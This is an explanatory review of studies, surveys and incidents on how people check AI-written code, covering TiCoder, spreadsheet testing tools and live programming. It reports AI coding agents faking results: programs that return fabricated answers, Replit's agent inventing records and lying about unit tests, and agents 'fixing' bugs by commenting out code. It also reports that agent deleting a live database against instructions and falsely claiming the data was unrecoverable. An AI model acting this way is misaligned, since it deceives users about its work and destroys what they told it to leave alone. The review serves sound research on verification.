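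There is good reason to expect people to detect vacuous work more easily than silent defects, since almost any new list will expose a stored answer, but several may fail to reveal a silent defect. This helps only people who try a new list, however, and the studies give little reason to think that novices do so unless someone suggests it.

Some vacuous programs also produce answers that look different every time. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) identifies five ways in which models fabricated answers to programming problems. The easiest to recognise was a placeholder labelled as such in a comment, but these made up only 16% of the cases in which the model hadn't attempted the problem. The hardest to recognise was a routine that put the problem's number through a series of multiplications and other operations and returned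 the result, without ever reading the problem itself. It appeared in 792 functions, ran in under a tenth of a second and never crashed.

A beginner wouldn't expose this routine by trying a second problem, since the answer would change, as it should. If she opened the file, she would see a lot of arithmetic, as she would expect. To catch the routine, she could try a problem whose answer she knew, or give the program the same problem under a different number and see whether the answer stayed the same.

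## Controlled experiments on tools that help people check programs

A novice who knows to test a program on another input still has to choose one, and a bad choice reveals nothing. A verification aid is a tool or presentation meant to help a person judge whether work is right. Some aids choose the input for her, and others show the steps the program takes to reach its answer. Experiments have compared people who had these aids with people who did not.

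### A question that separates several programs

TiCoder, the tool from Lahiri's group, has an AI write several programs and several possible tests for the same request. It runs every test on every program and asks the user about the test that best separates the programs. The user replies that the test is right, wrong or nonsensical, and the tool discards the programs whose behavior conflicts with the user's answer.

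Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give each test a score:

score = min(passing, failing) ÷ max(passing, failing)

Here "passing" and "failing" are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test. A test scores 1 if half the programs pass it and 0 if all or none do.

In one example, the user wants a program that accepts a text only if it consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore, such as aa_bb. The AI writes three candidates. Program A wrongly allows a capital letter at the start, program B wrongly allows more than two runs, and program C is correct.

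| Test written by the AI | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a text that starts with a capital | passes | fails | fails | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Accepts a text with three runs, like aa_bb_cc | passes | passes | fails | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 |
| Accepts aa_bb | passes | passes | passes | 0 ÷ 3 = 0 |

The tool won't ask about aa_bb, because the answer couldn't separate the candidates. If it first asks whether the program should accept aa_bb_cc, the user says no, which rules out both A and B. If it first asks about the capital letter, a "no" rules out only A. The question about aa_bb_cc then scores 1, because it separates B from C, and a second "no" leaves C.

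Two of the AI's three tests have the wrong expected answer, so a tool that only counted passed tests would rank A first and the correct program last.

The method would also work for the mailing list. Suppose there are four candidates: the real program, H2, a program that deletes every copy of a repeated name, and one that sorts the cleaned list. The question "Should [Dee, Cho] stay as it is?" scores 1 because two candidates leave the list alone and two change it. When the secretary answers yes, she rules out H2 and the sorting program. Her original demo then separates the other two.

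This works only if the candidates differ. If they all return the same stored answer, or are all based on the same misreading of the request, every test scores 0 and the tool has no basis for choosing which question to ask.

A useless question can also get the highest score, because programs that crash aren't counted. In one case with 80 candidates, a test on an empty list made 61 crash, while 8 passed and 11 failed. Its score of 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, was the highest available. But an empty list had no meaning in the request, so the correct reply was that the test made no sense, which rules out no candidates.

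### Fifteen programmers and five candidates

To test whether the questions help people, Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 Microsoft staff and PhD students, most with over five years of Python experience. Each person did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced without being asked to. Participants could run the programs but not edit them, and had to say which one, if any, was correct.

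One assistant showed all five candidates immediately. The two versions of TiCoder first had people answer questions about two tests. One version showed each test with an answer and had people judge whether that answer was right, while the other showed only the input and had people supply the answer.

| | No questions | Judge a given answer | Supply the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
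| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence, out of 20 | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The only statistically significant difference in correct choices was between 40% and 84%. Both versions significantly reduced the mental load people reported. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance. Without help, people were wrong more often than right but still rated their confidence at 13.5 out of 20.

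The unaided programmers mostly lacked a good input to try. On the underscore task, three of them chose the wrong program. One ran none of the programs, and the other two wrote their own tests, but none exposed the bug. The tests also helped people discuss the tasks. On a task about "increasing contiguous subsequences", unaided participants had trouble phrasing a question to the researchers until they thought of an example.

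Part of the improvement could come from having fewer programs to choose from. Correct replies left three or four of the five candidates, which would raise the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to between 25 and 33%. That is a rise of 5 to 13 points, compared with the total gain of 44. But few people guess blindly, and a shorter list could help the others more. Someone who has already ruled out two bad programs has a one in three chance with the remaining three, which rises to one in two if the tool removes one of those. Giving the unaided group the same shortened list would have shown how much of the gain came from having fewer choices.

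A bigger limitation for novices is that these participants could program. Answering the questions doesn't require programming skill, but choosing among the remaining three or four candidates did. So the secretary would have to keep answering until the tool had only one program left, or several that behave alike.

### One wrong reply removes every right program

One task involved finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw that answer agreed with it, but when the tool hid it and participants had to give their own, half said 3.

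TiCoder discards every program that conflicts with the user's answer, so when a user made the natural slip of starting to count at 1, it discarded the correct program and kept ones that returned 3. After that, the only right response was to say that none of the remaining candidates worked.

The risk of rejecting a correct program grows with the number of questions. If a user answers each question correctly 90% of the time, a correct program has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of remaining after five questions. Fakhoury and colleagues consider an option to skip a question essential for this reason. The secretary shouldn't guess when she can skip.

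Judging a given answer may be less safe than it looks, because the answer that people saw for [1, 2, 4, 6] happened to be right. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might have accepted 3 if the AI had proposed it. In the underscore task, both tests had wrong answers and everyone who judged them said so, which is somewhat reassuring. But in one of those tests, the given answer was that the program should accept "Hello_world", which breaks the rule about lowercase letters. That error is much easier to notice than the detail that determines the missing number. The Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions often missed wrong answers.

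Fakhoury and colleagues also used a correct program to answer the questions, simulating a user who never makes a mistake. On 427 short Python problems, the program GPT-4-32k offered first was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one yes-or-no question and 84% after five. Nearly all the benefit came from the first question, which helps users who tire quickly or make mistakes.

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 45.97 percentage points within five questions, but the results in its main table average only about 33 points, even for the version in which the user supplies the answers. The three strongest models gained 16 to 22 points because they were more often right to begin with. These figures are all upper limits, since real users make mistakes, and current models would have even less room to improve on such short problems.

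### Ticks and coloured borders

Spreadsheet users resemble the secretary more than Microsoft programmers do. Around 2000, a group at Oregon State University and its collaborators developed a method called What You See Is What You Test for people who write formulas but have no training in software testing. *Software Engineering for End-User Programmers* (Cook, Prabhakararao and colleagues, 2004) reports that nearly all the group's studies used second- or third-year business students.

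The user ticks a cell when its value looks right. Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which turns purple and then blue as the user ticks values that depend on it. Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology*, illustrate this with a sheet for ordering pens and paper clips. One cell reports whether the order is within budget, and its formula has a separate branch for each case. If the user ticks the answer for one order, the border turns purple, because she has approved a value from only one branch. To turn it blue, she has to try an order on the other side of the limit.

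The colours show how many of the connections between cells helped produce values the user has approved. This is stricter than code coverage, because running a formula isn't enough. But the user still decides whether each value is correct, so the border turns blue even if she ticks a wrong one.

The coloured borders helped people in two early experiments. *WYSIWYT testing in the spreadsheet paradigm* (Rothermel, Cook and colleagues, 2000) reports that people with the borders tested more of a spreadsheet's connections, with less repetition. *Incorporating incremental validation and impact analysis into spreadsheet maintenance* (Krishna, Keller and colleagues, 2001) reports that people with the borders made more of their changes to a spreadsheet correctly. Neither improvement required teaching people testing theory.

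The results were less encouraging when people built their own spreadsheets. *WYSIWYT* experiments had used an unfamiliar research program and ready-made spreadsheets, so *An empirical evaluation of a testing and debugging methodology for Excel* (2006) had people create spreadsheets in Excel. The method had no effect on whether the spreadsheets were correct, but it significantly reduced the effort of creating them, and participants rated its help very highly. Their ratings are therefore poor evidence that the method made their work more accurate.

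Checking AI work is probably more like the earlier experiments, since the user receives something she didn't write. But the students in those experiments could open any cell and read a short formula, while an AI-written program has no such cells unless a tool creates them.

The method has another weakness that matters greatly for vacuous work. Fisher and colleagues treat any cell whose formula doesn't refer to other cells as an input, and inputs count as fully tested. If an AI types 371 into the cell that should count the club's members, the cell gets the thin black border of an input and never turns red. A user who knows what the borders mean could notice that a total has the border of a typed-in number, but someone who only looks for red would conclude that nothing needed checking. Extreme mutation tools similarly fail to flag empty functions.

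### Help with finding an input

At some point, many users of the coloured borders could see that a cell needed more testing but couldn't think of values that would test it. The group added a button, Help Me Test, that searches for suitable inputs. The user then judges the new result, as with TiCoder. In performance trials, the search succeeded in under four seconds about 90% of the time.

The evidence that this helps people comes from a small study described on the results page of Oregon State University's *End-User Software Engineering* project. Twelve people modified a spreadsheet while thinking aloud, and the six who had the button did much better than the six who didn't. Those with the button tried their own values first, turned to it when they ran out of ideas, and used it often after that.

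The order in which they worked suggests that a tool for novices shouldn't take over from the start. The secretary shows what she wants through her own first examples. The tool becomes useful when those examples pass and she doesn't know what else to try.

### Persuading people to state rules

Ticking a value approves one result for one set of inputs. The Oregon State group also let people attach a rule to a cell, usually a range of allowed values. The spreadsheet checks these rules continuously. They are a simple form of the properties used in property-based testing.

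One example is a weekly payroll. Hours for each weekday must be between 0 and 8, so the total for five days must be between 0 and 40. The formula for the total mistakenly adds Tuesday twice. The tool calculates from the daily ranges that the formula can produce anything from 0 to 48 hours (6 × 8 = 48). This doesn't match the user's range of 0 to 40, so the tool circles the conflict in red.

This can expose an error that isn't visible in the current numbers. If somebody worked 30 hours, including 8 on Tuesday, the faulty formula gives 38. That looks like a normal week and lies within the allowed range, but the two ranges still disagree.

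In an experiment with 59 end users, Burnett, Cook and Pendse tested whether such rules help people find bugs. Everyone had the coloured borders, and one group also had rules that the researchers had written in advance. The group with rules fixed significantly more bugs and worked faster. This shows that good rules help people without programming training, but the secretary would first have to get such rules.

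In *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming*, Wilson, Burnett and colleagues (2003) tried to get people to write their own rules for what values a spreadsheet cell may hold. They gave 16 business students two spreadsheets to test and repair, one for weekly pay and one for grades, and never mentioned rules. Whenever a student pressed the Help Me Test button, the tool also attached a guessed rule to the cells it had changed. The guesses were deliberately bad, such as a range from −1 to 0 for Monday's hours.

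A student who found this odd could point at it to read a short explanation, which included an invitation to correct the range and the benefit of doing so. Once she changed the range to 0 to 8, the tool circled any value outside those limits and stopped suggesting negative hours.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the first rule | 13 min 26 s | 3 min 40 s |
| Share of rules made by correcting a guess | 74% | 33% |

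Fifteen of the 16 students wrote rules, 279 in total. By the second task, most rules no longer started from one of the tool's guesses. Wilson and colleagues counted 95% of the rules as correct, meaning identical to those researchers had devised for the same cells.

This is much better than the Brown University students did when they had to say what a correct output looks like, but the rules here were also much easier. Anyone who has had a job can say how many hours fit in a working day, whereas "every name in the input is in the output" links two lists and has to hold for every name. I would not expect the same students to reach 95% on rules of that kind.

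The red circles led to real repairs. Across both spreadsheets, the tool drew 93 circles, and a correct repair followed 48 of them.

| Spreadsheet | Value outside its range: circles followed by a repair | Conflicting ranges: circles followed by a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly pay | 3 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Grades | 15 of 29 | 20 of 43 |

All students in the study had the guessed rules, so some might have found the same bugs without them. The time limit also stopped students before they could deal with everything.

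An AI could use the same trick with the secretary by proposing that a cleaned list always contains exactly three names and letting her correct it. The guess has to be obviously wrong, because a plausible rule gives people little reason to stop and think. The incomplete "common elements" specification was plausible, and expert reviewers approved it.

Range rules are also poor at catching vacuous work. A total that is always 0 lies between 0 and 40, just as H3's empty list satisfies every rule about the names in it. Comparing ranges helps if the program contains a formula that can only produce 0, because the range 0 to 0 doesn't match 0 to 40. But if someone has typed in a number, there is no formula from which to work out a range to compare.

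How a tool presents its warnings also seems to matter. A study listed by Oregon State University compared two styles of interruption during debugging. The researchers found several reasons to mark a problem and let users attend to it when they are ready, and no reason to interrupt them immediately.

### Effects on overconfidence

People who build spreadsheets tend to believe their spreadsheets contain no errors, though Cook and colleagues cite experiments in which over 60% did. They write that in all of the Oregon State experiments, people who used the tools had a more appropriate level of confidence. In Wilson and colleagues' study, students' ratings of their own work correlated moderately strongly with its actual correctness, at 0.66 for the payroll and 0.52 for the grades. These ratings matched correctness far better than did those of the Python users who missed silent defects.

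The likely reason is that the spreadsheet showed people evidence about their work while they were doing it. A red border marks a cell that nobody has checked, so someone who sees six of them has reason to feel less sure of their work.

*Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* tested an easier way to reduce overconfidence. People who were told what percentage of earlier students had made errors on the same task became less confident, but feeling less sure doesn't reveal where the error is. The business staff who read explanations of AI analyses had a prominent warning on every task and still missed serious flaws. A warning is probably most useful when it comes with something specific to check.

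### Watching the values change

The spreadsheet tools were designed for formulas that people write themselves. More recent tools try to make AI-written code as open to inspection as a spreadsheet. One approach, live programming, shows the values inside a program as it runs. For the mailing-list program and the secretary's demo, the display might look like this:

| Name the program reads | List of names kept so far |
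|---|---|
| Ana | Ana |
| Ben | Ana, Ben |
| Ana | Ana, Ben |
| Cho | Ana, Ben, Cho |
| Ben | Ana, Ben, Cho |
| Dee | Ana, Ben, Cho, Dee |

H2 would show the four stored names with no steps before them, so a person who can't read code could see that the program never used her list. The routine that turned a problem's number into a fake answer would be harder to recognise, because H2 would show many changing values, and she would have to notice that none of them came from the problem itself.

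In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested a display that shows a program's values live. They recruited 17 Python users, 15 of them students. Eight used the display, and nine had to run the code themselves. Each person had five AI suggestions and ten minutes for each of two tasks. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none of the suggestions was right. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, and two of the suggestions were right.

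All six failures to judge the suggestions came from the group without live values. Three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One of them had never run it, and the others had tried only one suggestion and didn't notice that two pairs were tied. One also trusted a code comment that incorrectly said the program resolved ties alphabetically. In the other three failures, on the dog task, people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were good. One had tested them all but forgot which had looked decent.

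On each task, three people failed without the display and none failed with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. A difference that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Ferdowsi and colleagues didn't plan this comparison, so it is only a hint that the effect is real.

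On the dog task, people with the display also spent less of their time in the panel of suggested code, 14% compared with 30% for people without the display. That is promising for people who can't read code, but everyone in the experiment could, and they had to read it to know which value belonged to which step.

### Breaking a formula into columns

Spreadsheets can show the steps without any code. *ColDeco*, a tool from Microsoft, splits the calculation behind an AI-generated column into helper columns, one for each intermediate step. It also groups the rows and shows a short table of examples that the formula treats differently.

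Suppose the secretary asks for a column that turns each member's full name into a first initial and a surname. The helper columns could show the first word of the name, its first letter and the last word. All three are right for Ana Silva, but for Ben de Souza the last-word column shows only "Souza", so she can see which step dropped "de". On a list of four hundred members she might never reach that row, so the table of examples should put a two-word name beside a three-word one.

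In the experiment, 24 people verified AI-written programs using some of the tool's features at a time, and the researchers concluded that each feature was useful by itself. That is weaker evidence than a count of how many wrong programs people accepted with and without the tool. Virk and Liu nevertheless cite helper columns and diagrams of linked steps as improving people's ability to diagnose errors. Their own results agree with their suggestion that such displays may be more reliable than prose explanations.

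Helper columns have this advantage over prose only when a tool, not the AI, fills them by running the formula. An AI can describe a step that its program doesn't contain, but the tool can't produce results for a missing step.

### AI reviewers

A second AI can also help the user check a program by reading it and listing possible errors. The user still has to decide which of the reported errors are real, and many may be false alarms, as with the failures of AI-written property tests.

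The reviewer can also overlook omissions, as the AI reviewers of Litvak's psychology papers did. But that result covers only what the AI reported. People's decisions after reading such reports could be better or worse.

The secretary should ask for an example with each alleged error, as she would with a failed test. An alleged error without an example could still be real, since it might concern security, but she can't tell on her own whether it is.

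A useful experiment would have novices judge both working programs and programs that only look finished, with and without a reviewer's help. If the reviewer only made people more suspicious, they would reject more programs of both kinds.

### What each aid demands

The effects in the table come from different tasks and measures, so they don't rank the aids.

| Aid | What the user must do | Participants | Effect | Main weakness |
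|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiCoder, answer shown | Judge whether an answer is right | 15 programmers | 84% correct choices, against 40% without it | One wrong reply discards every right program |
| TiCoder, answer hidden | Work out the answer | The same 15 | 64% correct choices, not a significant gain | Half gave a wrong answer to one unusual case |
| Ticks and coloured borders | Judge the value in each cell | Mostly business students | Better testing and more correct changes, but no more correct spreadsheets in Excel | A typed-in answer counts as tested |
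| Help Me Test | Judge the result for a suggested input | 12 people, 6 with the aid | Much better at modifying a spreadsheet | Doesn't always find an input |
| Rules written by researchers | Investigate conflicts | 59 end users | More bugs fixed, in less time | Someone has to supply the rules |
| Rules prompted by bad guesses | Correct the guess | 16 business students | 15 stated rules, 95% of them correct | Ranges can accept vacuous answers |
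| Live values | Follow values through the code | 17 Python users | No failed judgements among 8 people, against 5 of 9 without it | Not significant on either task alone |
| Helper columns | Check each step on a few rows | 24 people | Researchers judged each feature useful | A stored answer has no steps to show |

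## Surveys of users and reports of incidents

The people in these experiments knew that researchers were studying how they judged a program. Surveys cover what people say they do in their ordinary work, and incident reports describe a few cases in which checking failed.

### How scientists say they check

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses scientists' accounts of one recent task for which they had used AI. The survey ran in July and August 2025 and produced 527 accounts, 506 of them detailed enough to classify. Nearly all the respondents were in the United States, mostly at universities, and the largest group were student research assistants. They had a median of six years' programming experience, and most used ChatGPT rather than an agent. They know far more about programming than the secretary, but their most common task was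 data handling, which includes removing duplicates.

When asked in an open question how they had decided that the output was acceptable, 52.8% of respondents described running the code, 22.5% inspecting what it produced, 19.4% reading the code, and 2.8% unit tests. About half mentioned only one check.

All three vacuous mailing-list programs run without an error, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that when code handles data, the fact that it ran is little evidence that it works. Some of these people probably did more than look for error messages, because the category includes everyone who wrote something like "I tested it". One scientist did the same kind of check as the secretary did with [Eli, Eli, Fay], making two small files "for which the answer was easily determined" and running the code on them.

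People relied on running the code more in accounts of debugging than in other accounts. In 31 of the 88 debugging accounts, it was the only check, and people typically wanted to see whether the original error had gone. An AI can make an error message disappear by switching off the part of the code that caused it, so a repair can pass this check without fixing the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues think it matters most whether a check brings in evidence from outside the exchange between the person and the AI. Four of the checks in their data clearly do: consulting a reference, comparing with a known result, asking a colleague and calculating by hand. At most 99 of the 506 accounts, about a fifth, mention any of these four, and the number is lower if some accounts mention more than one.

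Respondents' confidence in their own verdict was almost unrelated to how many checks they reported (r = 0.05). It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI (r = 0.33) and in their ability to do the task alone (r = 0.30). Respondents with less than about four years' experience tended to trust the AI more than themselves, but didn't report fewer checks than the others.

### How developers in Bangladesh say they check

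Professional programmers don't always read AI-written code thoroughly either. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, of whom 77% were software engineers and only one was a non-coder. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of the code before running it, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately.

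Of the 29 people who read every line, a quarter of the group, 21 had programmed for at least eight years. Only about one in nine people with up to seven years' experience did so. A novice who follows the advice to "read the code before you use it" is therefore doing something that most working programmers don't do.

All but one of the 116 respondents said they had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read less carefully reported this more often (ρ = −0.53). Latif and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation may partly reflect how conscientious people are in general, since each respondent supplied both answers.

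They also watched 14 developers build a small application with AI, then asked each to explain, fix or change part of it. Three couldn't find the relevant code, and two of them had checked their work almost entirely by looking at the screen, as the secretary would. Another participant accepted code he doubted because he had already paid for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. A novice who pays for each attempt may be tempted to do the same.

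### Why the figures for unit tests differ

The surveys seem to disagree about how many people use unit tests.

| Check | Scientists, open answer | Developers, list of options |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Unit tests | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | 20.7% |

The developers' figure is 1.4 times the scientists' for running the code but more than nine times as high for unit tests. The way the question was asked probably explains much of this difference. Latif and colleagues let people choose several options from a list, which reminds respondents of checks they use only sometimes. O'Brien and colleagues asked an open-ended question about one occasion. They also counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a test suite, so the first row may include some unit tests.

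Software engineers don't seem to use unit tests more than scientists do in general. On a separate question about all their programming, not only the AI's code, 28.7% of the scientists said they used unit tests regularly, compared with 26.7% of the developers. The 2.8% is best read as the share who thought unit tests worth mentioning for one task, and the 26.7% as the share who count them among their usual checks.

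### What self-report leaves out

Neither survey could verify what respondents did. Some may have exaggerated how careful they were, while others wrote "I ran it" without mentioning that they had compared the answer with one they knew. Both surveys recruited volunteers through professional networks or online communities and left out people who had given up on AI tools.

Vacuous work poses a further problem because people can report only the faults they have noticed. If the secretary were still using H2 and had never seen a wrong list, she would truthfully write that she ran the program and it worked. The finding that nearly every developer had accepted a bug covers only bugs that someone later noticed.

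Both samples also include almost no non-programmers, and most of the scientists weren't using agents that can write and run their own tests. The surveys show that skilled people often settle for light checks, but not how often novices do or how often a light check is enough. Looking at a chart, for example, may be enough to check a small change to its colours.

### Lemkin's project on Replit

Jason Lemkin's experience shows how a light check can fail. He is an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies. In July 2025, he spent more than 100 hours using the agent on the vibe-coding platform Replit to build a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) called him a software engineer, but he later wrote on SaaStr's site that he had built more than ten applications "without writing a line of traditional code". He knew the software business much better than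 the secretary does, but he depended on the agent for the programming.

At first Lemkin was pleased that the agent tested its own work, which he called "super cool" in a post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By the fourth day, according to Gizmodo, the agent had written fake reports, invented people and made "a parallel, fake algorithm to make the system appear functional". On the eighth day, Lemkin posted that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and "lying about our unit test", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

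The agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. It also told him that nobody could restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, and it worked.

The invented people, the fake algorithm and the false test report are closer to vacuous work than the deletion that made the headlines. A failed batch job, rather than a test, led Lemkin to discover the deception. In a post quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, he wrote that he caught it when he "pushed Replit to explain why" the job had failed.

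| What the agent produced | Check that would probably have exposed it | Could Lemkin have run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented people | Look for a few of the records in the original data | Yes |
| Fake algorithm | Enter a case with a known answer | Yes, if he could work out one answer |
| False test report | See the test software's own output | Only with a display the agent couldn't alter |
| Claim that nobody could restore the data | Try the rollback | Yes, and he did |

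The first check is the secretary's rule P2, that every name in the output must also be in the input. The agent's data would probably have failed it, because one of the databases the agent made held 4,000 fictional people, according to SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production*. The Brown University students forgot this kind of rule most often.

The false test report is the hardest of the four for a non-programmer to detect. Lemkin could have asked the agent to delete a feature and rerun the tests, but the agent could have misreported that run too. He needed to see the results directly from the software that ran the tests.

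Lemkin could also have looked up the rollback in Replit's quick-start guide, which described it and mentioned database changes, according to The Stack. But the same passage says that a rollback affects the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have doubted that it covered live data. Lemkin settled the question by trying the rollback. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim from the agent.

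Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve the rollback and add a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. He also said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documents. These measures address the deletion and perhaps the false claim about recovery, but they wouldn't stop an agent from inventing people or test results.

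Masad confirmed the deletion, but the accounts of fake data and false test results rest on Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" adds little evidence, because the same system had wrongly reported that the data were lost.

### Repairs that remove the feature

Lemkin kept using such tools, and his later posts describe a less obvious failure. He writes that agents often told him they had fixed something when they had only "commented out the broken code", which means marking it as a note for the computer to skip. This removes the error, but the program no longer does what that code was supposed to do. If the secretary's program crashed while removing repeats and an agent fixed it this way, she could end up with H1.

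Using the repaired feature and looking at its effect would expose such a repair, but running the program again would not. A non-programmer can test features this way, and Lemkin now spends 30 minutes clicking through his whole application after every significant change. He also has an automatic check that runs every six hours, which he says has caught problems dozens of times. He recommends asking the agent to build this check, so it too could pass without testing anything. Turning off one feature on purpose would show whether the check reports the failure.

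Clicking through an application is less useful for catching occasional errors. Lemkin's calculator for company valuations performed real calculations but had an ordinary bug. Although it passed his basic tests, it was wrong by 37% for some deals under $5 million. He took three weeks to notice because the error appeared only with particular deal structures.

### Moltbook, which worked but was not secure

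Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and chat, attracted a great deal of attention in early 2026. CTech reports that its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote that he "didn't write one line of code" for it. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's whole database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, this exposed 1.5 million access keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents.

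According to Neowin, the fault was that Moltbook's database had no rules about what each visitor could see. The website sent every visitor's browser a key to the database, which is normally safe because such rules are in place. When Wiz requested data without logging in, the database returned the access keys instead of the error or empty list that a protected database would have returned.

No check for vacuous work would have revealed that the access rules were missing. Agents could post and others could read the posts, so any example Schlicht tried as an ordinary user could have given the right result. Deleting features one at a time wouldn't have helped either, because there were no access rules to delete.

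Schlicht could have stated the most important rule, that strangers must not be able to read private messages. Testing it was harder because he would have had to know that a visitor can contact the database without going through the website's pages. SaaStr suggests a simpler test for non-programmers, which is to log in as one user and edit the web address to try to reach another user's data. That test is worth doing, but it would probably have missed Moltbook's fault because it doesn't check direct access to the database.

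He would most likely have needed an expert, but only briefly, because Wiz found the exposed key within minutes. SaaStr puts the usual price of a full professional audit at $5,000 to $15,000. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

One part of Moltbook may have only looked finished. An earlier Fortune article (2026) quotes Nagli as writing that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or "just a human with a script". If Schlicht had asked for a network that only AI could use, that feature was missing. A person could have discovered this by posting as an agent, though that test would have revealed nothing about the database.

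### What incidents cannot show

Many articles about an incident can rely on one person's account. Much of the coverage of Lemkin's project repeats the same posts, so those articles are not independent evidence of what happened. Later summaries can also add errors. An AI-generated entry in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

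Incident reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many similar projects went well or failed unreported. The cases that reach the news are unusual. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his project daily, and Moltbook was already famous when Wiz looked at it. Faulty work also goes unreported when it looks finished enough that nobody notices the fault, and a total that has always been wrong is much harder to notice than a missing database.

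DAPLab's catalogue avoids some of this, since it draws on hundreds of failures, including half-finished applications and silent faults. But researchers built the applications and searched them for problems, so the catalogue doesn't show what a non-programmer would have accepted. Estimating that would require checking every program in a random sample of those that non-programmers use, including the ones whose owners are satisfied.
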